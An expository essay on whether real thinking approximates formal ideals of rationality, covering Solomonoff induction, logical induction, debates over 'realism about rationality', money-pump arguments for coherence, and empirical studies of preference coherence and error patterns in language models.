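The reasoner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts what comes next. Her hypotheses are all the programs that some chosen computer can run. She uses the weights in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) and proceeds as follows:

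1. Give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the sequence so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that output 0 next, and of those that output 1. Each total's share of the whole is the probability of that bit.

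Suppose there were only three programs, with the invented lengths below, and the reasoner has seen 0101.

| Program | Length | Weight | After 0101 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | Discarded | – |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | Kept | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 bits | 1/512 | Kept | 1 |

The probability that the next bit is 0 is (1/32) / (1/32 + 1/512) = 16/17, or about 94%. The second step is ordinary conditionalisation. The new part is the starting credences, which favour short programs but do not exclude any.

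The method's success is easiest to explain when a program of K bits generates the sequence. The reasoner gives this program a weight of 2^−K and never discards it, so the probability she assigns to the whole true sequence can't fall below 2^−K. That probability is the product of the probabilities she gave to each true bit as it arrived. Whenever she gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most K times, however long the sequence continues. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors at about the complexity of the sequence.

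Solomonoff proved a more general result that also covers sequences involving chance, as long as some program can calculate the probabilities. K is now the length of the shortest such program. The error at each step is the squared difference between the reasoner's probability for a 1 and the true probability. The expected total of these errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most about K ln 2 / 2, which is about 347 when K is 1,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) counts the error for 0 as well as for 1, which doubles the bound, and also adds a constant. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the key result that justifies using the method for long sequences of low complexity.

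The bound is useful only for long sequences. After a million predictions, a total squared error of at most 347 means an average of at most 0.000347, which is like being wrong by about two percentage points each time. But if the sequence involves no chance, someone who knows nothing and always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 at every step, so she takes 1,386 steps to reach 347. For shorter sequences, the bound does not guarantee that Solomonoff's reasoner does any better than she does.

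The theorem also depends on three features of the reasoner that either no person or machine could have or a theorist must choose arbitrarily.

No computer could run Solomonoff's method, which predicts every computable sequence with a finite total error. Suppose a program could do this. We could then write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the bit to which the first gives the lower probability. The first program's squared error on this sequence would be at least 0.25 at every step, so its total error would grow without limit. Solomonoff's method therefore needs more than any finite amount of computing, whereas searching the whole tree of chess games needs an enormous but finite amount. The argument also shows that every real prediction program, however good, fails completely on some pattern barely more complicated than the program itself.

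*Her opinions depend on the chosen computer.* Programs have different lengths in different programming languages. If the 5-bit and 9-bit programs in the table swapped lengths, the probability of another 0 would be 6% instead of 94%. A translator lets one general-purpose computer run another's programs, so the lengths can't differ by more than the translator's length. This difference doesn't matter over an infinite sequence, but a translator of 1,000 bits could double the bound from 347 to 693. Two reasoners with unlimited computing power can therefore disagree about how many black-nosed quokkas we should see before generalising.

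*She stands outside the world she predicts.* She considers every world that a program could generate, but she isn't a program herself, so none of those worlds contains her. This is harmless when she predicts the movements of the planets, but it matters a great deal when she predicts a conversation she takes part in, or a world in which someone could switch her off. Soares made a similar point in reply to Cannell, saying that researchers need to know how a reasoner could model a world that it is inside.

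### Nearly ideal predictors

Li and Teng ask whether a predictor that comes close to the ideal inherits the ideal's guarantees. The question arises for neural networks trained to predict sequences from many sources. If training succeeds perfectly, such a network predicts exactly like a Bayesian whose starting credences match how often each source appeared in training. Li and Teng credit this explanation of what networks learn to Grau-Moya and colleagues, who proposed approximating Solomonoff's reasoner by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs.

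Real training only approximates the ideal, and Li and Teng measure the shortfall by η (eta), the network's average extra loss in bits. They prove that in an environment of complexity K, the total error can reach the order of K + η × 2^K. If η is 0.01 bits, the second term is about 10 when K is 10, about 10,000 when K is 20, and about 10 million when K is 30.

The proof shows how such a small flaw can do so much damage. Suppose the ideal reasoner gives some opening stretch of a sequence a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. We can build a predictor that copies the ideal predictions except after this opening, where it tosses coins instead. Each coin toss adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average loss, so 10,000 of them add at most 0.01 bits. In an environment where that opening always occurs, the predictor will make all 10,000 bad predictions.

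When Li and Teng average over environments, weighted by the starting credences, the extra error is only of the order of η. Large extra errors occur only in environments that the ideal reasoner considers very unlikely. They suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on broad tests but can fail badly on unusual tasks, and why extra training on neglected tasks helps. The theorem doesn't establish that any actual network fails like this, since it is about the worst predictor that one could construct within the permitted shortfall. But it does show that we can't assume a nearly ideal predictor will do nearly as well as the ideal one in the particular environment we care about.

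Teng had worked on a similar contrast before, in the simplex method, a standard technique for allocating resources. The method can take an impossibly long time on specially constructed problems, yet it is fast in practice. Teng and Daniel Spielman showed that these bad cases are so isolated that a small random change to the problem is typically enough to escape them. Someone who knew only the worst case would have advised against a very useful method. Finding out whether the rare failures of a nearly ideal predictor are as easy to avoid would require a separate study of the environments people meet.

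### A market in mathematical statements

Solomonoff's reasoner knows what every program will output, so she can't be uncertain about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner who can be uncertain about it. The paper gives the example of a computer that runs a program you know, to calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. You may be unsure of the answer, but you need only think for longer to find it.

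Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Hacking's relaxed axioms leave open what a person's credences should be before she notices a logical connection. They fill the gap by treating credences as prices in a market:

- For every mathematical statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in the statement will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.
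- A slow, mechanical process proves theorems one after another, and everyone can see the results.
- Traders look for ways to profit from the reasoner's prices. They can use any strategy that a computer can work out in *polynomial time*, which roughly means that the work doesn't explode as the market goes on.
- A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's gains can grow without limit while the possible losses stay below a fixed amount.

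A reasoner whom no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose that one in ten of the digits of π is a 7 and that nobody has a quick way of predicting the distant ones. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in statements like "the millionth digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell her one share for each digit. The trader would receive 20 cents every time and pay out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. If the reasoner kept pricing the shares at 5 cents, the trader could buy them instead and make 5 cents a share on average. So her prices for distant digits must settle at about 10 cents.

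This resembles the argument against the person who spends $105 on two bets that return $100. But a logical inductor has to be safe only from opponents who can find their bets efficiently, and a limited reasoner might manage that. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that does so by pooling more and more traders into a single firm, limiting what each can lose, and choosing prices each day at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

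This one condition implies a long list of properties, many of which earlier writers had proposed separately. A logical inductor's credences become coherent in the limit. It learns mathematical patterns well before it can prove them, for example that a certain program only produces numbers in a certain range. It comes to know its own current credences without running into paradoxes of self-reference, and to trust its future credences more than its present ones. Given unlimited time to think, it also predicts sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's reasoner. This doesn't conflict with the proof that no program can do so, because no program ever reaches that limit.

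Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe these as properties of "bounded reasoners" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version of the paper. The term is accurate, since a computer could run the algorithm, but it may give the wrong impression. In the original paper, they say that the algorithm wastes its resources, doesn't decide what to think about, and is "ultimately impractical". They also say that its properties hold only in the limit or after a wait whose length they can't usefully estimate.

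A property that holds only in the limit is compatible with almost any behaviour before then. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days. We could replace its first million days of credences with nonsense, and every theorem about it would remain true, because nobody can make unlimited profits in a million days. Solomonoff's bound is much more informative because it limits the total number of errors his reasoner can make, and early errors count towards that total.

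Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper with a 2014 proof about the gaps between prime numbers. The proof tempted them to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, according to which infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and they ask how much more confident it should have made them. Their theory doesn't determine an answer, since a logical inductor may have any credence in the conjecture on any given day. But like Hacking's account, it doesn't imply that mathematicians were wrong to be unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it.

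### The pull of mathematics

Theorists can also lose sight of the idea they set out to understand. Adam Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, discusses this in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), where "deconfusion" means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about. He describes rushing to turn a vague idea into a definition and then, relieved to be doing mathematics again, studying the definition without checking whether it fits the idea. In Mäki's terms, the surrogate becomes a substitute. Shimi admits that he did this with a definition of what it is for a system to pursue a goal, until his colleague John Wentworth pointed it out.

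He also warns against judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Sophisticated tools, elegance and great generality impress mathematicians, but an elegant definition that misses an important part of the idea is worse than a clumsy one that includes it. The best recent work he knows of mostly uses basic mathematics, such as simple probability and set theory.

Shimi suggests three remedies to try before settling on a definition: listing what it should include and exclude, imagining that it has failed and looking for the reason, and trying several definitions that conflict with one another. Wentworth adds in a comment that he rarely trusts a definition based on fewer than three different uses. Garrabrant told Shimi that he keeps his ideas vague for a long time and writes them formally only when they have taken shape. Shimi gives the opposite advice to philosophers and social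 scientists, who he thinks should usually build more mathematical models than they do.

Logical induction does fairly well by these standards. Garrabrant and colleagues collected requirements from decades of earlier work and showed that many of them follow from a condition about trading, which is some evidence that the requirements capture a real idea. But the requirements on a list can all omit the same important thing. Most of the ones they proved concern what happens eventually, and someone with a deadline would have ranked speed near the top.

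These checks are especially important when the target doesn't exist yet, as with the future machines that MIRI studied, because nobody can compare the model with the real thing. Theorists can still compare problems by difficulty, since a task that is impossible with unlimited computing power is also impossible with less. But a solution that depends on unlimited computing power doesn't carry over to a reasoner with less. Shannon's perfect player, for example, provides a clear definition of a good move but no quick way for an ordinary player to find one.

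This inference requires that the limited reasoner face the same problem with fewer resources, and another commenter on Soares's essay doubted that it does. A reasoner with unlimited power can describe the whole world in terms of its smallest parts, so she must work out what "carbon atom" corresponds to in a description that never mentions one. A limited reasoner never has such a description. She switches between rough and detailed models as she needs them, as physicists do with water, and has to make sure that "carbon" refers to the same things in each. Soares could reply that nobody had explained how the limited reasoner should connect her models either. But if the commenter is right, anyone who started from the Jupiter-sized computer would have been working on a different question from the one a real machine has to answer.

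## Does real thinking come close to any single formal ideal?

Biologists can't do without the concept of evolutionary fitness, which is roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces. Yet they have no formula for it comparable to the physicist's formula for momentum, which is mass times velocity. A full formula for fitness would have to cover the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

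In 2018 Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, asked which of these is more like intelligence. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute that followed, credits him with the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum. A realist in this sense expects there to be a simple and powerful theory of thinking, an ideal way of making decisions, and an objectively right credence for any body of evidence, even for a thinker with limited computing power.

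Ngo was sceptical, because both human thinking and neural networks looked messy to him. He granted that people handle many problems evolution never prepared them for, which counts in favour of realism. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat even if no one can write a formula for its fitness.

In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as one about how much we can learn about the systems people will actually build from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. We can call one animal fitter than another without believing in perfect fitness, and he doubted that the idea of an organism with an endless life and endless offspring even made sense. Perfect rationality may be just as poorly defined, in which case theorists who start from an ideal reasoner and gradually add limits are starting in the wrong place.

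### What an inexact theory is good for

Abram Demski, who works on the kind of theory Ngo was questioning, agrees that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum. He doesn't think this matters much, because biologists still regard fitness as an important subject. He compares theorists like himself to biologists who see similarities across the animal kingdom and want somebody to discover evolution.

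A theory of fitness can make exact predictions, but it needs measured rates of reproduction to do so. Suppose half the beetles in a population are brown and half are green, colour is inherited, and brown beetles leave three offspring for every one that green beetles leave. Brown beetles will make up 75% of the next generation and 90% of the one after. Nobody could have derived the three-to-one ratio from the beetles' anatomy, so someone had to count the offspring.

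The calculation also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with shares of the population in place of credences and numbers of offspring in place of likelihoods. Like the calculation, the Bayesian theory of belief is exact about updating but not about the starting point. A doctor can use it to revise her starting credence but not to choose it.

Rohin Shah, another participant in the dispute, doubts that an inexact theory would help anyone build safe AI. He argues that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be reliable enough for the people working above it to ignore its details. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't think about the circuits that do the adding. Search engines depend on logic gates, but nobody could explain a search engine in terms of gates alone.

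Shah thinks an inexact theory supports only conclusions close to it. Evolutionary theory can explain that antibiotics become less effective with overuse because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. But someone trying to learn how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, rather than what makes animals evolutionarily fit. Shah thinks theories of rationality are several layers away from real AI systems, so he expects them to support little more than some interesting remarks about those systems.

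Demski replied that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, as in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He added that we can be confident in a system's security without predicting its behaviour in detail if the argument for its security rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that they are hard even to state with a theory several layers away from that system.

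Shah's argument is persuasive for engineering, but theories of rationality can still be useful elsewhere, because some of their uses need only one layer. Gigerenzer's advice to count people is only one step from Bayes' rule, and it helps doctors even though nobody has an exact theory of how doctors think. Shah's objection also differed from Ngo's. Judging by the wiki page, Ngo doubted that there was a mathematical theory to find, while Shah doubted that finding one would be enough.

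Ngo later wrote, in a comment on Alex_Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025), that he now endorses something very close to the realism he had criticised, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The comment doesn't explain why he changed his mind, so his earlier arguments still need an answer.

### The perfect lookup table

One of those arguments concerns Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block invented as a thought experiment. It consists only of a gigantic table that lists a response to every possible series of inputs. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo imagines a version whose table contains the best possible action for anything it could observe over the next million years. During that time, it would act exactly like an ideal superintelligence.

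Nobody could build this machine. Even if it received just one yes or no every second, after five minutes its table would need an entry for each of about 10^90 possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ngo's main complaint, though, is that Blockhead just looks up answers that somebody else has worked out, which is nothing like reasoning, so studying it would teach us nothing about how to work them out.

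Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian has the same defect. To consider every possible hypothesis, she has to simulate every way the universe could be, up to the moment the new evidence arrives. A person wondering why her electricity bill has gone up does not do this. He concludes that an "idealised version" of a process can be a different type of thing from the process itself, particularly when the idealised version is too complex for us to imagine.

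He also asks what it would mean to become more like the ideal. In a dialogue, a literal-minded character called Alice proposes a series of ways to imitate it, and Bob, a Bayesian, rejects almost all of them. For example, an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by making predictions before the evidence comes in, because she can work out afterwards exactly how probable each hypothesis made that evidence. People do gain by predicting first, because it stops them from adjusting their theories to fit the evidence. Bob eventually recommends that Alice use degrees of belief, start from base rates and revise her opinions often. Ngo thinks this is good advice, but that each piece of it should be judged on its own merits.

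One reader replied sarcastically that we should then abandon much of science too. Computer scientists judge algorithms by how they behave as inputs grow, and physicists describe a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. Both learn a lot about finite cases this way. Another commenter answered that we should be surprised when this works, and should check whether it does in each new field. For example, the algorithms that multiply matrices fastest in the limit are useless in practice. Ngo added that when a subject has no well-tested theory, people easily overrate its best mathematics, because "proofs are the only things that look like concrete progress".

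The examples differ in whether anyone knows how quickly the finite case approaches the limit. Chance variations in a gas shrink with the square root of the number of molecules. With 10^20 molecules they are about one part in ten billion, so a physicist can ignore them. We have no such assurance about thinkers. Logical inductors come with almost no guarantees about any particular day, and a predictor that is nearly ideal on average can still fail badly in a particular environment.

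A better reply is that people can use an ideal to find faults in a process that doesn't resemble it. One commenter describes working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, whose code many people had altered over the years. He realised that it was essentially multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence, but raising the two to different powers. He couldn't think of a good reason for the difference, so he investigated and found that his colleagues had chosen the powers using a test that partly reused the training data. They corrected the test and stopped adjusting the two powers separately, and the checker improved. Bayes' rule helped him find the fault, although the team kept a power other than the 1 that the rule prescribes.

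Blockhead is also less of a problem when we only want to evaluate answers. It would mark the gynaecologists' answers to the screening question perfectly, but it couldn't show them a method or explain how the successful ones had reached 9%. Ngo's argument therefore counts mainly against using the ideal Bayesian to explain how thinking works, and much less against using her as a standard.

### Does pressure make thinkers coherent?

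Real thinkers might still be getting closer to the ideal. According to a popular argument, incoherent thinkers lose out in ways that others can exploit, so learning or competition should make capable thinkers more coherent.

The usual illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose Tom prefers a holiday in Athens to one in Berlin, Berlin to Copenhagen, and Copenhagen to Athens, and will pay a dollar to swap any holiday for one he prefers. He has a ticket to Copenhagen.

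| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copenhagen | Berlin | $1 |
| 2 | Berlin | Athens | $2 |
| 3 | Athens | Copenhagen | $3 |

Tom now has the ticket he started with and three dollars less, and a travel agent could repeat the trades. He could refuse one of them, but then he would be acting against one of his preferences.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that a thinker can avoid certain losses without behaving as if she maximised expected utility, though some people conclude the opposite from cases like this. Theorems like Savage's are about people who obey a list of axioms, and they don't show that someone who breaks an axiom will lose anything. Showing that would take a separate argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument fails for *completeness*, the requirement that for any two options a person either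 prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

Nora's preferences are incomplete. She has been offered a job in Paris for $61,000 and would like it less at $60,000, but she can't rank it at either salary against a job in Rome. She isn't indifferent between Rome and Paris at $60,000, because if she were, another $1,000 would make her prefer Paris.

She seems open to exploitation too. She could swap Paris at $61,000 for Rome, since she doesn't prefer Paris, and then swap Rome for Paris at $60,000, ending up with a worse version of the job she started with. Thornley answers that she can adopt a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Paris at $61,000, she won't accept it at $60,000, so she keeps the job in Rome. The rule never requires her to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the worse Paris job to Rome.

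Tom can't escape the money pump this way. Once he has swapped Copenhagen for Berlin, the rule forbids him to take Athens because he likes it less than Copenhagen, even though he prefers it to Berlin. So the money pump is a good argument against cyclic preferences but a poor one against gaps in preferences.

Defenders of completeness can reply that Nora's rule fills the gaps in her ranking as she goes along, because after giving up the better Paris job she behaves as if she ranked Rome above the worse one. That is true of her choices from then on. But if she had started with the job in Rome and had never been offered the better Paris job, she could have accepted the worse one, so no single ranking describes what she would do in both cases.

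A more serious reply is that Nora can miss out on gains. Suppose she cares about pay and free time but has no set rate for trading one against the other. Next week her employer will offer her one of two changes, with equal probability. One adds three points of pay and takes away one point of free time, and the other adds three points of free time and takes away one point of pay. She considers neither change better or worse than her present arrangement, so she might refuse whichever she is offered. But if she decides now to accept either one, her expected gain is one point of pay and one point of free time. She should prefer that plan in both respects, so she has a reason to commit to it even though she had no view on either trade.

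This puts some pressure on her to close the gap but doesn't determine how she should close it. She would accept both changes at any exchange rate that values a point of free time at between a third of a point and three points of pay. The pressure also depends on what she expects to be offered, and if she resists it, she misses a likely gain but doesn't incur a guaranteed loss. Thornley is therefore right that the mathematics doesn't require every successful thinker to have complete preferences. Experiments are needed to find out how coherent capable thinkers actually become.

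### More orderly preferences

Researchers can run such experiments on language models because they can ask models of very different ability thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two events and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. Here, "preference" means only the tendency to choose one event over the other.

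The team then looked for cycles like Tom's. There are eight ways to answer the three questions about a set of three events, and two of them form a cycle. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate of cycles fell steeply as models became larger, to below 1% for the largest.

The team also fitted a *utility* to each event, a number representing how much the model favours it. Since the answers vary, they represented each utility by a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

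P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

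These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models have only a jumble of unrelated opinions. But the design makes it hard to detect gaps like Nora's. A model with no view must still answer "A" or "B", and if it always picks "A", its answers across the two orders cancel out and it appears indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, though they say decisiveness alone doesn't show that the preferences are coherent.

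A ranking can also be free of cycles without being about anything important. For example, a program that always chose the event with the shorter description would have no cycles. To check whether the utilities guide other behaviour, the team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, which suggests that the utilities carry over only to some extent.

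In one of the findings, larger models were further from the ideal. The team asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum after a delay of between one month and five years. As models became larger, their answers fitted *hyperbolic discounting* better and *exponential discounting* worse. Someone who discounts exponentially reduces the value of a sum by the same proportion for each month of delay, so she never changes her mind merely because time has passed, as someone who discounts hyperbolically can.

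Suppose someone values a future sum by dividing it by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. She values $1,080 next month at about $982, so she would rather have $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further off, she values the $1,000 at about $455 and the $1,080 at about $470, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, she will abandon that plan and take the $1,000. People show the same pattern. The trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, but it shows that a system can become more consistent at a single moment while coming to resemble a thinker who is inconsistent over time.

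The study also doesn't support the money-pump explanation of coherence, because nobody had taught the models to be consistent by exploiting their inconsistencies. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggest that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. A system that learns to predict what people write may pick up consistent preferences from the text, without ever being exploited for inconsistent ones.

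### Less systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models make consistent mistakes, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or erratic ones that serve no goal. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into *bias*, which is how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

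The arithmetic is easiest to see with numerical answers and squared errors. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model makes four attempts.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the calculation suited to probabilities.

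On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the team also compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

Giving models a larger budget for reasoning reduced error-incoherence, so it would be a mistake to conclude that more thinking causes erratic errors. A model may produce an unusually long attempt because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Combining several attempts also reduced error-incoherence.

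The results for model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made less incoherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how incoherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as more incoherent. These rankings reflect people's perceptions, which may partly depend on how much more we know about a university's confused aims than about an insect's.

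Error-incoherence also needs careful reading, because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 5, and a larger model has 1 and 3. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the larger model is less biased and less erratic. The share rises here because bias shrinks faster than variance, so a rising share doesn't by itself show that models are becoming more erratic.

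The two studies are compatible. One measured whether brief choices fit into a ranking, and the other measured whether repeated attempts at a task go wrong in the same way. A model could rank 500 events consistently and still make a different mistake each time it tries to repair the same piece of software. Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for the more capable systems released since. But the studies show that "more coherent" is too vague a description of what happens as thinkers improve, since a system can move towards the ideal in one respect and not in another.

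### Could a finite theory capture thinking?

A realist may answer that research is still at an early stage and that a complete theory will eventually explain both trends. In the first eight of a planned 24 notes on thinking, posted online in March 2025, one writer argues that no such theory is possible. The writer calls a project *infinite* if, after any finite amount of progress, the important work remaining exceeds what has been done. In the writer's view, mathematics is infinite in this sense, and so is the question of how one should think.

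If there is always more important mathematics to discover, the argument goes, there are always more concepts and methods for doing mathematics well. Doing mathematics is a large part of thinking and resembles the rest of it, so there must also be no end to the ways of thinking well. On this view, looking for the formula behind all thinking is like looking for the one grand theorem of mathematics.

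The human brain is finite, but the writer argues that this does not show that a theory of human thinking could be finite too, because specifying something is not the same as understanding it. We can specify a cube in a sentence, but it takes some work to see that each way of rotating it onto itself corresponds to a different shuffling of its four long diagonals. Similarly, knowing every number inside a neural network is not enough to understand it. Human thinking is even harder to understand, because people keep inventing words, concepts and tools that change how they think.

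The notes also reject the idea that a mathematician is an approximation to a machine that searches through every possible proof. She uses a limited stock of particular ideas, all of which that description leaves out. Ngo made a similar complaint about Blockhead. Solomonoff's reasoner is a good example, since we can define it in a few lines and still not know how any real scientist comes up with a hypothesis.

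The weakest part of the argument is its starting point. Mathematicians can go on proving theorems for ever, but the important work could still run out. If each discovery were half as important as the one before, the first ten would account for 99.9% of the total importance. The writer recognises this possibility and denies that mathematics is like that, but relies on an intuitive sense of importance and admits to being far from satisfied with the justification. The step from mathematics to thinking also depends on a broad resemblance between the two.

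Even if the conclusion is right, it rules out less than it seems to. The writer accepts that people can make substantial progress on an infinite project, and that some parts of thinking closely match exact theories, as clear mathematical proofs match formal logic. A cube has exactly 24 rotations, one for each way of rearranging its four diagonals, and no later discovery about cubes will change that. Similarly, a travel agent can use Tom's preferences to take his money whether or not anyone ever completes a theory of how he thinks.
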